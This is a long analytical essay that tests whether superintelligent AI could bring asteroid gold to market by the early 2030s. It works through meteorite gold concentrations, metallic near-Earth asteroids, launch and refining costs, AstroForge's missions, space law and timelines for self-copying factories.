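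The semiconductor analyst 朱坎, quoted by 格隆汇, thinks people greatly overestimate what superintelligence can do about physical barriers. He argues that it excels where answers are very easy to check, and that no prompt can create an industrial supply chain. His point about checking seems right. A computer can verify a mathematical proof in minutes, but finding out how a new drill wears over six months of use may take six months.

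Energy causes similar delays. Huxiu (虎嗅) points out that new computing power needs transformers, gas turbines and grid connections, which take years to deliver. Robots could build more turbine factories, but those factories would also need machine tools, special alloys and electricity.

However, such delays have not stopped the AI industry so far, apparently because enough money can shorten a queue or at least move a buyer to the front of it. According to the letter, operating computing capacity grows fifteenfold, from 0.5 gigawatts in 2024 to 7.5 gigawatts in 2026, with people doing nearly all of the construction.

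Amdahl's law applies to construction as much as to research. Suppose a project lasts ten years, with six years of design and labour and four years of waiting for tests, deliveries and permits. If AI and robots do the design and labour ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 years. If they do it a thousand times as fast, the project still takes just over four years. Finishing in less than four years would require shortening the waits.

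A superintelligence could probably cut some of the four years by running many tests at once, replacing others with better simulations, and choosing designs that use parts already in stock. None of these methods requires new physics, but they are poorly suited to a first asteroid mine, because nobody has run one and there is little data to put into a simulation.

In the letter, the first robots build data centres and chip factories, and Aschenbrenner expects the rent for an H100, a widely used AI chip, to reach hundreds of dollars an hour. In late November it was $3.10. If computing becomes that valuable, using robots to build data centres on Earth would pay much better than using them to mine gold in space. Asteroid mining would have to wait until there were robots to spare. With a doubling time of three months, the wait might be short, but with a doubling time of a year it could easily last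 beyond the early 2030s.

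## How much gold asteroids contain

The prediction depends on how much gold asteroids contain, which we can estimate without guessing about AI. Pieces of asteroids fall to Earth as meteorites, and chemists have measured the gold in them for decades. Metallic asteroids probably contain about as much gold per tonne as the ore in an ordinary gold mine on Earth, and stony ones contain much less.

### Why the gold is in the metal

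Gold is a siderophile, or "iron-loving", element, meaning it dissolves much more readily in molten iron than in molten rock. So do the six platinum-group metals: platinum, palladium, rhodium, ruthenium, iridium and osmium. When the young Earth melted, its iron sank to the centre and carried most of these metals with it. The American Museum of Natural History's *Metal meteorites* explains that this is why they are so rare at the surface.

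The earliest asteroids melted too. *Compositions of iron-meteorite parent bodies constrain the structure of the protoplanetary disk* (Zhang, Chabot and Rubin, 2024) dates the melting to within about four million years of the formation of the solar system's first solids. Iron collected in the middle of each asteroid and formed a core. Collisions later broke some of these asteroids apart, and most iron meteorites are pieces of their cores.

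The gold did not spread evenly through a core, because the core froze slowly and its composition changed as it froze. Chemists describe this with a ratio D, which is an element's concentration in the newly frozen metal divided by its concentration in the remaining liquid. If D stayed constant, the metal freezing at any moment would contain

concentration = D × C × L^(D − 1)

where C is the concentration in the original liquid and L is the fraction of the core that is still liquid. Suppose D is 0.5 for gold and 3 for iridium, which are only illustrative values. By the time a tenth of the core is left as liquid, the freezing metal contains about three times as much gold as the first metal to freeze, but only a hundredth as much iridium.

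In the IIIAB group of iron meteorites, which came from a single core, the metal with the most gold has the least platinum. *A revised trapped melt model for iron meteorites* (Chabot and Zhang, 2021) lists their compositions. The Astoria meteorite contains 0.49 parts per million (ppm, equal to grams per tonne) of gold and 14.9 ppm of platinum, while the Burns meteorite contains 2.59 ppm of gold and 1.9 ppm of platinum.

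### Meteorites and gold mines

*The IAB iron-meteorite complex* (Wasson and Kallemeyn, 2002) gives a narrower range for another large group of irons, mostly 1.4 to 1.6 ppm. The highest figure in *Gold in meteorites and in the earth's crust* (Jones, 1968) is 8.74 ppm, but that figure is old, and most irons contain far less.

Most stony meteorites are chondrites, which come from asteroids that never melted. A post in the Straight Dope message board thread *The practicalities of mining asteroids* gives their gold content as 0.1 to 0.37 ppm. This is a weak source, but the range includes the standard value of about 0.15 ppm for the most primitive chondrites.

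| Material | Gold (ppm) |
| --- | --- |
| Earth's crust, on average | 0.001–0.006 |
| Chondrites (stony meteorites) | 0.1–0.37 |
| IIIAB irons | about 0.5–2.6 |
| Main group of IAB irons | mostly 1.4–1.6 |
| Large open-pit gold mines | often around 1 |
| Underground gold mines | often 4–10 |

The same contributor says ore from the richest gold mines contains 1 to 3 ppm of gold, but this estimate is much too low. The Fosterville mine in Australia processed ore with more than 30 ppm in its best years.

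Asteroid metal with 1 ppm of gold is hundreds of times richer than the Earth's crust, but this comparison, which enthusiasts like, isn't very useful because nobody mines average crust. Miners look for places where hot water moving through cracks in the Earth has dissolved gold from a large volume of rock and deposited it in a small one. No known meteorite contains anything like a gold vein, and the gold in meteorites is scattered atom by atom through the iron.

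### Gold compared with platinum

*Precious and structural metals on asteroids* (Cannon, Gialich and Acain, 2023) contains the most careful comparison between asteroids and mines. Kevin Cannon is a geologist at the Colorado School of Mines, and his co-authors work for AstroForge, a company that wants to mine asteroids and helped fund the study.

Cannon and colleagues began with a quick survey of 83 elements, comparing the highest concentration of each in a database of meteorite analyses with good or typical ore on Earth. Only eleven elements approached or exceeded ore grade: the six platinum-group metals, iron, nickel, cobalt, magnesium and oxygen. Gold narrowly missed this cutoff, as did germanium, silicon and aluminium. They judged gold "marginal" and did not discuss it further.

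The study's conclusion about gold therefore rests on its roughest part, a single maximum from a database that, according to the study, contains outliers and data-entry errors. But such errors are more likely to make a maximum too high than too low, so a closer look would probably not have made gold look more promising.

Cannon and colleagues did much more for the platinum-group metals. They collected measurements from 15 publications, including 618 of iridium and 548 of platinum but only 40 of rhodium. Where a meteorite lacked a measurement, they estimated the missing value from its iridium content. Collectors have found many more pieces of some asteroid cores than of others, so a simple average would mostly describe the well-sampled cores. To avoid this, they drew ten meteorites from each group, favouring those with the most complete measurements, and repeated the draw 100 times.

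| Percentile | Platinum-group metals in iron meteorites (ppm) | In deposits on Earth (ppm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| 50th | 40.8 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 107.9 | 7.4 |

The typical iron meteorite is thus about ten times as rich in these metals as the typical deposit on Earth, but it has no such advantage in gold. This part of Aschenbrenner's argument would be much stronger if he had predicted a collapse in the price of platinum.

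The new figures are lower than the ones enthusiasts had used for years, which came from Kargel's *Metalliferous asteroids as potential sources of precious metals* (1994). Kargel used measurements of iridium alone and assumed that the other platinum-group metals, and gold, occur in the same proportions to iridium as in primitive meteorites. On that assumption, an iron meteorite with 40 ppm of iridium would contain about 59 ppm of ruthenium, because the ratio of ruthenium to iridium in primitive meteorites is 1.47.

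Cannon and colleagues found that ruthenium, rhodium and platinum level off in the irons richest in iridium, while palladium falls. Kargel's method gives totals of more than 300 ppm, but the richest iron they found has about 230 ppm. The method also fails for gold, at least in the IIIAB irons, where gold is lowest when iridium is high. AstroForge would presumably have preferred higher numbers, which makes the study easier to trust.

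Even the new figures are upper limits for an asteroid, since they assume pure metal. Most asteroids that look metallic probably also contain rock, and astronomers cannot tell from a distance how much gold the metal contains.

Many stony asteroids contain grains of metal that a machine could separate from the crushed rock, which would partly make up for the shortage of metallic asteroids. If a stony asteroid has 0.2 ppm of gold and is 15% metal, and all the gold is in the metal, the separated grains contain about 1.3 ppm, as much as many iron meteorites. The miner would still have to crush nearly seven tonnes of rock for each tonne of grains.

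Some stony meteorites also contain microscopic nuggets in which platinum-group metals make up several per cent of the weight. These nuggets aren't a source of gold, because they consist of metals that turn solid at very high temperatures, and gold isn't one of them.

### Matching a year of gold mining

The world's mines produce about 3,600 tonnes of gold a year. At one gram per tonne, an asteroid mine would have to process 3.6 billion tonnes of metal to match them. The size of a solid sphere with that mass follows from its density:

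diameter = (6 × mass / (π × density))^(1/3)

Iron-nickel metal weighs about 7.8 tonnes per cubic metre, so the miners would need a sphere of it about 960 metres across every year.

The next table repeats the calculation for other grades. It assumes that the miners recover every gram and that the stony asteroid is a loose pile of rubble weighing 2 tonnes per cubic metre.

| Source | Gold (ppm) | Material to process each year | Diameter |
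| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron like the Burns meteorite | 2.6 | 1.4 billion tonnes | 700 m |
| Iron with one gram per tonne | 1 | 3.6 billion tonnes | 960 m |
| Iron like the Astoria meteorite | 0.5 | 7.2 billion tonnes | 1.2 km |
| Stony asteroid | 0.2 | 18 billion tonnes | 2.6 km |

For comparison, Cannon and colleagues put the world's output of iron ore at about 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Gold miners on Earth also process billions of tonnes of ore a year, so the quantity is not implausible in itself. But that takes an entire industry with air, water, roads and mechanics, none of which a new asteroid mine would have at first.

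Selling the other metals would help pay for the mining at first. At the median grade in the Cannon study, 3.6 billion tonnes of metal would also yield about 147,000 tonnes of platinum-group metals, compared with the roughly 450 tonnes the world mines each year. Their prices would collapse long before the mine produced enough gold to affect the gold price, and gold sales would then have to cover most of the operation's cost.

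The difficulty is the low concentration of gold in asteroids, not the total amount. Eros, a stony near-Earth asteroid that a NASA spacecraft orbited in 2000, has a mass of about 6.7 trillion tonnes. At 0.2 ppm, it would contain more than a million tonnes of gold, several times the above-ground stock of roughly 220,000 tonnes. But a miner would have to process five million tonnes of rock for each tonne of gold.

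### Metallic asteroids near Earth

Astronomers know of more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids. As of 2021, radar had confirmed only one of them as metal-rich, according to Sanchez, Reddy and colleagues in *Physical Characterization of Metal-rich Near-Earth Asteroids 6178 (1986 DA) and 2016 ED85*. That asteroid, 1986 DA, is about 2.8 kilometres across. 2016 ED85 has a very similar infrared spectrum, but without radar data it is only a candidate.

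An asteroid's spectrum is the pattern of light it reflects at different wavelengths. Many minerals leave a recognisable dip in this pattern, but metal doesn't, so astronomers often have to infer metal from the lack of dips, even though some rocky materials have similar spectra. Radar is a better test because metal reflects it strongly, but the asteroid has to pass close enough to a powerful transmitter. The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which made the radar observations of 1986 DA, collapsed in 2020.

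Radar results are uncertain too. Astronomers calculate the radar albedo, the strength of the echo for an object of that size, and estimate the density near the surface from it:

radar albedo = 4 × radar cross-section / (π × diameter²)

density = 6.944 × radar albedo + 1.083

1986 DA, the best-studied metallic asteroid near Earth, has a radar cross-section of 2.4 square kilometres. Early researchers estimated its diameter at 2.3 kilometres, which gives a radar albedo of 0.58 and a density of about 5.1 tonnes per cubic metre. The newer estimate of 2.8 kilometres lowers the albedo to 0.39 and the density to 3.8. Sanchez and colleagues give a density range of 2.3 to 6.5, and the lower end is not much denser than ordinary rock.

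Estimates of the share of asteroids that are metallic vary widely. Elvis (2013) assumes in *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* that 4% of near-Earth objects are metallic and that half of those are rich in platinum-group metals. In a Slashdot post, *Small Near-Earth Asteroid Surfaces Have Few Precious Metals, Study Finds*, RockDoctor puts the metallic share at about 0.5% and describes a survey of 42 asteroids that found no metallic ones.

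The survey is inconclusive because even if 4% of asteroids were metallic, a random sample of 42 would contain none about 18% of the time. There are roughly 900 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, so between 5 and 36 of them would be metallic, depending on which estimate of the metallic share is used. Kargel expected about six to be both metallic and rich in precious metals.

Sanchez and colleagues also estimated that 1986 DA contains 31 billion tonnes of metal. Its spectrum suggests that it is 85% metal, and they assumed that the interior resembles the surface. At a concentration of 0.6 ppm, which they took from Kargel, the metal would contain about 18,800 tonnes of gold.

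Kargel's method was faulty, but a gold content of 0.6 ppm is close to what chemists measure in IIIAB irons with a lot of iridium. If the metal froze late, as the Burns meteorite did, the total could reach 81,000 tonnes.

The lower figure equals about five years of mine production, or 9% of the above-ground stock, and extracting it would require taking apart an entire asteroid nearly three kilometres wide. By the same estimate, 1986 DA contains 2.6 million tonnes of platinum-group metals, 140 times as much as its gold.

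### Why asteroid valuations mislead

Politicians and scientists have long put prices on asteroids. In 1962, US Vice President Lyndon Johnson said that people would someday bring home an asteroid containing billions of dollars' worth of metals (quoted in Russell and Mokal, 2024). The simplest way to estimate an asteroid's value is to multiply the tonnage of each metal by its current price, which assumes that the price would stay the same however much metal arrived.

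For 1986 DA, Sanchez and colleagues used a formula from Kargel that lowers prices as production rises:

new price = old price × (new production / old production)^−0.6

If a company sold the metal over 50 years, the asteroid would add about 18,000 tonnes of platinum a year to a world output of around 170 tonnes, and the price would fall by 94% under the formula. The asteroid would add only 376 tonnes of gold a year, which would lower the gold price by about 6%. The formula ignores the above-ground stock, so it is cruder for gold than for platinum, but it still suggests that an asteroid mine could ruin the platinum market with little effect on the price of gold.

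With these corrections, Sanchez and colleagues value the precious metals in 1986 DA at $11.65 trillion, including about $1 trillion of gold. They did not estimate the cost of obtaining these metals.

The most famous valuations concern 16 Psyche, an asteroid about 220 kilometres across in the main belt between Mars and Jupiter. The blog post *Mining Asteroids* (2025) gives the usual figure of $10,000 quadrillion for the iron alone, about 100,000 times the world's yearly economic output. Psyche has a mass of roughly 23 quadrillion tonnes, so this is about $440 a tonne, a plausible price for scrap iron. Whoever calculated the figure seems to have treated the whole asteroid as iron and assumed that somebody would buy all of it, although it equals about ten million years of iron ore mining at the present rate.

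Zimmerman's *Thar's gold in them there asteroids!* quotes a report that values Psyche's "gold and other precious metals" at $700 quintillion, 70 times the figure for the iron. This can't be right even at current prices, because every tonne of Psyche would have to contain about $30,000 of precious metals. At $2,000 an ounce, the gold price Zimmerman uses, that is about 470 grams of gold. The richest iron in the Cannon study contains half that weight of platinum-group metals per tonne, and most of those metals cost less than gold. Zimmerman also describes a chart comparing metallic asteroids with the Earth's reserves, in which gold is the only metal that asteroids don't have more of.

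Most researchers now think Psyche is a mixture of rock and metal, with metal making up perhaps 30% to 60% of the volume. Its density is about 4 tonnes per cubic metre, roughly half that of iron-nickel, so if it were all metal, it would have to be half empty space.

Psyche's surface may be more metallic than its interior. When Sanchez and colleagues modelled the asteroid's spectrum, the best match was 94% metal. They mention a theory that would explain the difference, in which molten iron once erupted through a rocky outer layer and covered it.

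NASA launched a spacecraft to Psyche in October 2023, and it should arrive in mid-2029, according to *Metals from asteroids* (Sarfo, 2023). The spacecraft's instruments can measure the iron and nickel at the surface and look for the magnetic field of an ancient core. They can't detect gold at one part per million, so a mining company would still have to land and take samples.

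## Mining an asteroid and bringing the metal to Earth

Spacecraft have so far brought about 127 grams of asteroid to Earth. Nearly all of it came from two carbon-rich asteroids. If these contain as much gold as similar meteorites, the samples hold about 20 micrograms, worth less than a cent. To obtain gold by the tonne, a company would have to choose an asteroid, fly machines there, hold them to the surface, collect metal, separate the gold and send it home. Space agencies have done most of these steps on a tiny scale, but nobody has separated the gold.

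Japan's Hayabusa returned in 2010, after seven years, with less than a milligram of dust. Its successor, Hayabusa2, took six years and roughly $260 million to bring back 5.4 grams from the asteroid Ryugu. NASA's OSIRIS-REx left in 2016 and returned in 2023 with 121 grams from the asteroid Bennu, at a cost of $1.2 billion, according to The Space Review's *The new wave of asteroid mining ventures*. That is about $10 million per gram. At that cost, a mine that found one gram of gold per tonne of asteroid would spend $10 trillion on each gram of gold.

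This comparison is unfair to miners, because the scientists wanted clean, carefully documented samples and never tried to collect in bulk. But at a rounded gold price of $150 a gram, or about $4,700 an ounce, the mine would have to cut its costs by a factor of about 67 billion to break even.

### Choosing an asteroid

Telescopes can't measure how much gold an asteroid contains, so a company would have to send a probe first. No spacecraft has sampled a metallic asteroid. The probe could analyse the metal on the spot, but gold is hard to measure at one part per million. Bringing a sample back to Earth instead would take longer.

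AstroForge, which helped fund the Cannon study, has a list of about 28 asteroids that it thinks are metal, Aerospace America reports. But on its website, the company says about 300,000 asteroids are rich in metals and within reach, which is over seven times the number of near-Earth asteroids of any kind that astronomers have found. Elvis treated only about 2.5% of near-Earth objects as easy to reach, and estimated that about ten were worth mining for platinum-group metals.

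The easy targets also tend to be small. 2022 OB5, the asteroid AstroForge chose for its 2025 mission, is about 100 metres across. If it is solid metal with one gram of gold per tonne, it contains about four tonnes of gold, as much as the world's mines produce in ten hours.

### The journey and its delta-v

Distance matters less in space than on Earth, because a spacecraft coasts most of the way. Propellant goes into changing speed, first to leave Earth and then to match the asteroid's orbit. The total of these changes is the delta-v, and the rocket equation turns it into mass:

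starting mass / final mass = e^(delta-v / exhaust speed)

The exhaust speed is about 3.7 kilometres per second for a methane engine like Starship's and about 30 for an electric ion engine. The table gives the propellant needed to deliver one kilogram from low Earth orbit. The figure for the metallic asteroid 1986 DA is a rough estimate based on its orbit.

| Target | Delta-v (km/s) | Propellant, methane engine | Propellant, ion engine |
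| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ryugu | 4.7 | 2.6 kg | 0.17 kg |
| Bennu | 5.1 | 3.0 kg | 0.19 kg |
| 1986 DA | about 7 | 5.6 kg | 0.26 kg |

Ion engines, which Hayabusa2 used, look far better. But their thrust is very low, so they have to run for months or years and usually need a higher delta-v for the same trip.

The flight time follows from the shape of the orbit. On the cheapest route, the spacecraft coasts along half an ellipse around the Sun, which takes

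flight time in years = ½ × ((r₁ + r₂) / 2)^1.5

where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from the Sun at the two ends, measured in multiples of the Earth's distance. The cheapest route to 1986 DA ends at the far point of its orbit, about 4.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The flight therefore takes about 2.3 years each way. Good opportunities for it come only about once every 4.7 years, the time the asteroid takes to go around the Sun.

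### Holding on and collecting metal

Gravity on 1986 DA is about 6,000 times weaker than on Earth. A one-tonne digger there would weigh as much as 160 grams does on Earth, so pressing a drill into the ground would push the digger off the surface. Anything that left the surface faster than about two metres per second, the speed of a slow jog, would never fall back.

Attempts to hold on to asteroids and comets have a mixed record. The European lander Philae carried harpoons to fix itself to a comet in 2014, but they failed to fire, and it bounced for about two hours. OSIRIS-REx avoided the problem by touching the asteroid Bennu for only about six seconds. The surface was so loose that the sampling arm sank half a metre into it before the thrusters pushed the spacecraft away. China launched Tianwen-2 in 2025 with arms that can drill into an asteroid to anchor the spacecraft.

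Miners on Earth blast rock into pieces, but solid iron-nickel tends to bend and tear instead of shattering. Loose metal grains on an asteroid's surface would be easier to mine, because magnets could collect them. Engineers have proposed enclosing a small asteroid in a bag and mining it there, so that nothing floats away.

The 121 grams collected by OSIRIS-REx is still the record for material taken from an asteroid. The Space Review reports that Karman+, a start-up that wants to mine asteroids for water, hopes to dig up kilograms of material on a mission proposed for 2027, but won't bring any of it to Earth.

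### Separating the gold

For each tonne of gold, a mine would have to process a million tonnes of metal. Crushing the metal doesn't help much, because the gold is spread through the iron as individual atoms. Mines on Earth usually dissolve gold out of crushed rock with cyanide, but this method needs a lot of water and works badly when the gold is inside iron.

A better candidate is an industrial process for refining nickel. Under heat and pressure, carbon monoxide reacts with iron and nickel to form gases:

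Fe + 5 CO → Fe(CO)₅

Ni + 4 CO → Ni(CO)₄

Carbon monoxide turns the iron and nickel into gases, leaving the gold and platinum-group metals as a residue. Heating the gases releases the carbon monoxide, so the plant can use it again. The process works on Earth, but nobody has run it on an asteroid. Turning a tonne of iron into gas takes about 2.5 tonnes of carbon monoxide. If a plant lost a ten-thousandth of its carbon monoxide in each cycle, it would lose 250 tonnes for every tonne of gold it recovered.

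Melting the metal would avoid the gas but need a lot of power. Even with no losses, melting a million tonnes of iron takes about 390 gigawatt-hours, or 45 megawatts for a year. AstroForge's *DEEPSPACE-2* lists 2 kilowatts of power for the company's next spacecraft.

Shipping the unseparated metal to Earth makes no sense for gold, because a tonne of it would contain $150 worth.

### The flight home

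Bringing pure gold to Earth is probably the easiest part. A tonne of gold is a cube 37 centimetres across, so the mine's output would fit in a small capsule. OSIRIS-REx's capsule survived re-entry at about 12 kilometres per second, and Apollo capsules weighing more than five tonnes survived it at 11 kilometres per second. A cargo from 1986 DA, taking the route that needs the least fuel, would arrive at almost 14 kilometres per second. No spacecraft has returned that fast, so the capsule would need a better heat shield. A parachute failure would matter less than usual because a hard landing doesn't damage gold, but the company would still want to control where the capsule landed.

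Asteroid miners might not bring the metal to Earth. AstroForge's *The Next Frontier of Deep Space* suggests that asteroid material could go to the Moon to support industry there.

### The companies that have tried

Two American start-ups, Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, made asteroid mining fashionable in the early 2010s. The Google executives Larry Page and Eric Schmidt backed Planetary Resources, which put small test satellites into Earth orbit. It ran short of money, and a blockchain company bought it in 2018. Another space company bought Deep Space Industries a few months later, and neither start-up ever sent anything to an asteroid.

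AstroForge, founded in January 2022, has gone further. By early 2025 it had raised $55 million.

| Spacecraft | Launch | Aim | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brokkr-1 | April 2023 | Test a small refinery in Earth orbit | The refinery never started |
| Odin | February 2025 | Fly past 2022 OB5 | Communications failed after about a day |
| Autonomy-1 | Planned for early 2027 | Fly in Earth orbit without commands from the ground | |
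| DeepSpace-2 | Planned for 2027 | Reach and photograph a metallic asteroid | |

AstroForge's Brokkr-1 is the closest anyone has come to testing the separation step. The company took 20 days to pick out the satellite's signal from those of more than 50 others and then had trouble with its solar panels, according to Payload's *AstroForge Provides an Update on its Brokkr-1 Demo Mission*. Футуро's *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах у 2027 році запустить першу у* confirms that the refining never began. Later missions have focused on navigation and communication, so AstroForge has not yet shown that it can refine anything in space.

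Odin cost only $3.5 million, and AstroForge built it in eight and a half months after a supplier had spent about two years on an unusable version. The company's best guesses about what went wrong are that the solar panels didn't open properly or that the spacecraft tumbled and couldn't point its antennas at Earth. AstroForge's *Our Missions* lists Odin's distance travelled as 300,000 kilometres, less than the distance to the Moon.

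DeepSpace-2 weighs 200 kilograms and will cost around $10 million. After leaving a lunar lander called IM-3, it will swing around the Moon and fly for three to nine months. AstroForge's pages variously describe the mission as a flyby, a rendezvous and a landing, and Aerospace America says the spacecraft might crash into the asteroid. DeepSpace-2 was supposed to launch in 2026, but IM-3 has been delayed to 2027, according to *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026).

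Payload's *AstroForge Completes its DeepSpace-2 Spacecraft* reports that AstroForge's chief executive, Matt Gialich, expects mining missions before the end of the decade. That would fit Aschenbrenner's timetable, but the company is seeking platinum-group metals rather than gold, and its spacecraft have yet to reach an asteroid.

### Launch costs in late 2026

Launching things into orbit has become much cheaper, according to figures Contrary Research took from SpaceX's 2026 stock market filing. The historical average was about $18,500 per kilogram. The first version of SpaceX's Falcon 9 lowered this to about $2,700, and the larger Falcon Heavy to $1,400. SpaceX says Starship, its giant new rocket, could cut the cost by 99% or more. If that means 99% off the historical average, the cost would be $185 per kilogram.

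Customers don't automatically get these savings. The list price of a Falcon 9 rose from $70 million in 2025 to $74 million in 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*. At that price it can carry 5.5 tonnes to a high transfer orbit, or about $13,500 a kilogram. Only a serious competitor, or SpaceX mining asteroids itself, would bring the price close to SpaceX's cost. SpaceX has shown little interest in mining so far, and its IPO prospectus mentions asteroid mining only in passing, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*.

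Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, despite losing an engine on each stage (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026). On 14 November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time, but the booster missed its planned catch and came down in the sea (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*, 2026). SpaceX still has to show that it can fly the same vehicle again quickly. To carry heavy cargo beyond low orbit, it also has to refuel Starship in space, which it had "not yet demonstrated or attempted", according to the filing quoted by Joey Roulette and Echo Wang.

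### Could a gold mine in space pay for itself?

*A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining* (Hein, Matheson and Fries, 2018) models the sale of water in space and of platinum on Earth. It starts with a simple calculation and adds the reuse of spacecraft, several spacecraft per mission, and the fall in cost as more are built. It then varies the price of the material, the mass of the spacecraft and its throughput (how much material it processes in a given time).

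These quantities allow a quick test for gold. The income that a kilogram of machinery earns over its lifetime is

income = throughput × lifetime × gold content × gold price

Suppose the machinery lasts five years and the metal contains one gram of gold per tonne.

| Metal processed each day, per kg of machinery | Lifetime income per kg of machinery |
| --- | --- |
| 1 kg | $274 |
| 10 kg | $2,740 |
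| 100 kg | $27,400 |

DeepSpace-2 costs about $50,000 a kilogram. Machinery at that price couldn't break even in any of these cases, even if launches were free.

The bottom two rows are also unrealistic for a mine that melts its metal. To melt ten times its own mass a day, the mine would need about 160 watts per kilogram of machinery, and space solar panels supply roughly 100 watts per kilogram of panel. The carbon monoxide process might need less power, but it needs heavy pressure vessels and pumps. One kilogram a day per kilogram of machinery seems a reasonable guess for an early mine.

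At that rate, the mine could just about turn a profit if everything else went well. With Starship at $185 a kilogram and ion engines for the rest of the trip, transport might take up about $220 of the $274. That would leave $54 for building the machinery, which is more per kilogram than an ordinary car costs. Very cheap robot labour could conceivably build it for that, but a modest fall in the gold price would eliminate the profit.

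AstroForge claims it could earn a margin of about 85% on platinum-group metals, compared with about 7% for mines on Earth. That is hard to accept as stated, because in early 2025 the company's policy adviser asked Congress to make the government the "offtaker of last resort", meaning it would buy the metal if nobody else wanted it.

In a 2012 report, researchers at the Keck Institute for Space Studies estimated that a robotic spacecraft could bring a 500-tonne asteroid into orbit around the Moon for about $2.6 billion, with six to ten years of flight. At one gram per tonne, the asteroid would contain half a kilogram of gold, worth $75,000. The researchers wanted the asteroid for science and for astronauts' supplies, and the price may be reasonable for those purposes.

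### Who would own the gold?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming any part of outer space, including asteroids, but has no explicit rule about extracted material. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell the asteroid resources they obtain. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters of these laws compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean.

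Critics reply that taking apart a whole asteroid looks a lot like appropriating it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would put asteroid resources under international control, but the United States, Russia and China have not ratified it. A company could therefore probably sell its gold legally in America. However, it can't own the mining site, so a rival might land nearby after the company had paid for all the prospecting.

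### Working back from 2032

The two schedules below work backward from a first commercial cargo landing in December 2032. The fast schedule assumes a year to design and build the mine (slightly longer than Odin took), AstroForge's upper figure for the outward flight, and a six-month return flight. The other uses OSIRIS-REx's actual development and flight times. Both allow one year of mining.

| Step | Fast schedule | At OSIRIS-REx's pace |
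| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold lands on Earth | December 2032 | December 2032 |
| Gold leaves the asteroid | June 2032 | August 2030 |
| Mining begins | June 2031 | August 2029 |
| The mine leaves Earth | September 2030 | May 2027 |
| Design begins | September 2029 | January 2022 |

At OSIRIS-REx's pace, design would have had to begin in the month that AstroForge was founded. The fast schedule is still possible, but the company would have to know by September 2029 which asteroid to mine. The prospector would fly for nine months and take measurements for three, so it would have to leave by about September 2028. The schedule leaves no time for a failed launch or a trial run of the refinery at an asteroid.

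Failures are common in this kind of work. Foust notes that only one of the four robotic Moon landers flown so far in a NASA programme for private companies fully succeeded. If the prospector and the mine each had a 50% chance of working, the plan would have a 25% chance of success.

It is already almost too late to bring metal back from 1986 DA in 2032. The flight would take 2.3 years each way and the mining would take one year. Even if the asteroid were in the right place, the machines would have to leave by the middle of 2027, before the letter's predicted date for superintelligence.

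The first cargo would also be small. One Starship can carry roughly 100 tonnes to low orbit. If 100 tonnes of machinery reached an asteroid and processed its own mass in metal each day, it would produce about 37 kilograms of gold in a year, worth $5.5 million.

### What AI could speed up

AI could most obviously help with design. It could also search telescope data for metallic asteroids, write the flight software and diagnose failures. Ground tests are harder to shorten, because AstroForge keeps its spacecraft at extreme temperatures for long periods to see what breaks.

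Autonomy matters even more, because at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun a radio signal can take more than 15 minutes to arrive, so nobody on Earth could react in time to steer a digger that is starting to slip. OSIRIS-REx already guided itself to the surface of Bennu by comparing camera images with a stored map. AstroForge is developing an AI control system called Solo, which will make decisions on DeepSpace-2 without carrying them out. Autonomy-1 is then supposed to fly without any commands from the ground (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). Running a mine would take far more autonomy than this, but autonomy should improve quickly if Aschenbrenner is right about AI.

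Orbits limit how much AI can shorten a mission. AI can find the best route, but it can't move the asteroid closer or make a launch window come sooner. A spacecraft with more propellant can take a faster route, and cheap Starship launches would lower the cost of carrying the extra propellant. AI might also design better engines, perhaps nuclear ones, but somebody would still have to build, test and license them. Even with these improvements, the flight would take months.

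### Sending many mines at once

A superintelligence could shorten the schedule above by sending dozens of prospectors at once and building the mines before the results came in, accepting that many would fail. Spacecraft as cheap as Odin make this affordable. With enough money, this could plausibly deliver some gold by 2032.

Delivering enough gold to affect its price is much harder. To match the output of the world's gold mines, the machines would have to process about 3.6 billion tonnes of metal a year. If each machine processed its own mass every day, together they would weigh about 10 million tonnes. Earth's factories could make that much machinery, since they produce roughly the same mass of cars in a month.

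The problem is launching the mines. SpaceX has put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit since 2023, more than 80% of everything the world launched (Fortune, 2026). Musk is aiming for 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030 (Wall, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*, 2026). At 100 tonnes each, those launches would carry a million tonnes a year, so launching the mines would take ten years, not counting propellant. SpaceX also wants to use those launches for its own satellites, including a million for AI computing.

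### Factories that copy themselves

Building most of the machines in space would get around the launch limit. In 1980 a NASA study described a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that could make a copy of itself in a year. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Philip Metzger and colleagues, 2013) gives a more detailed proposal, which involves landing about 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over some 20 years. The first machines would make crude parts from local material and import the rest, and each generation would make more of its own parts. The Moon would end up with 156 tonnes of equipment, and growth could continue without further investment from Earth. Sending 41 tonnes instead of 12, to support faster manufacturing, could raise the final amount to as much as 40,000 tonnes.

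A superintelligence might do this much faster, and energy doesn't rule it out. Suppose that a tonne of machinery includes 100 kilograms of solar panels, which produce 10 kilowatts near the Earth's distance from the Sun, and that making another tonne takes 100 gigajoules. The panels would then collect enough energy for a copy in about four months. At 1986 DA's farthest point from the Sun, where sunlight is 20 times weaker, they would need more than six years.

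Growing from 100 tonnes to 10 million takes about 17 doublings. If the first factory started work at the beginning of 2031, it would reach that size in 2047 if it doubled every year, and in 2035 if it doubled every three months. The three-month case is a little faster than the energy estimate allows, and it also assumes that the first factory works perfectly.

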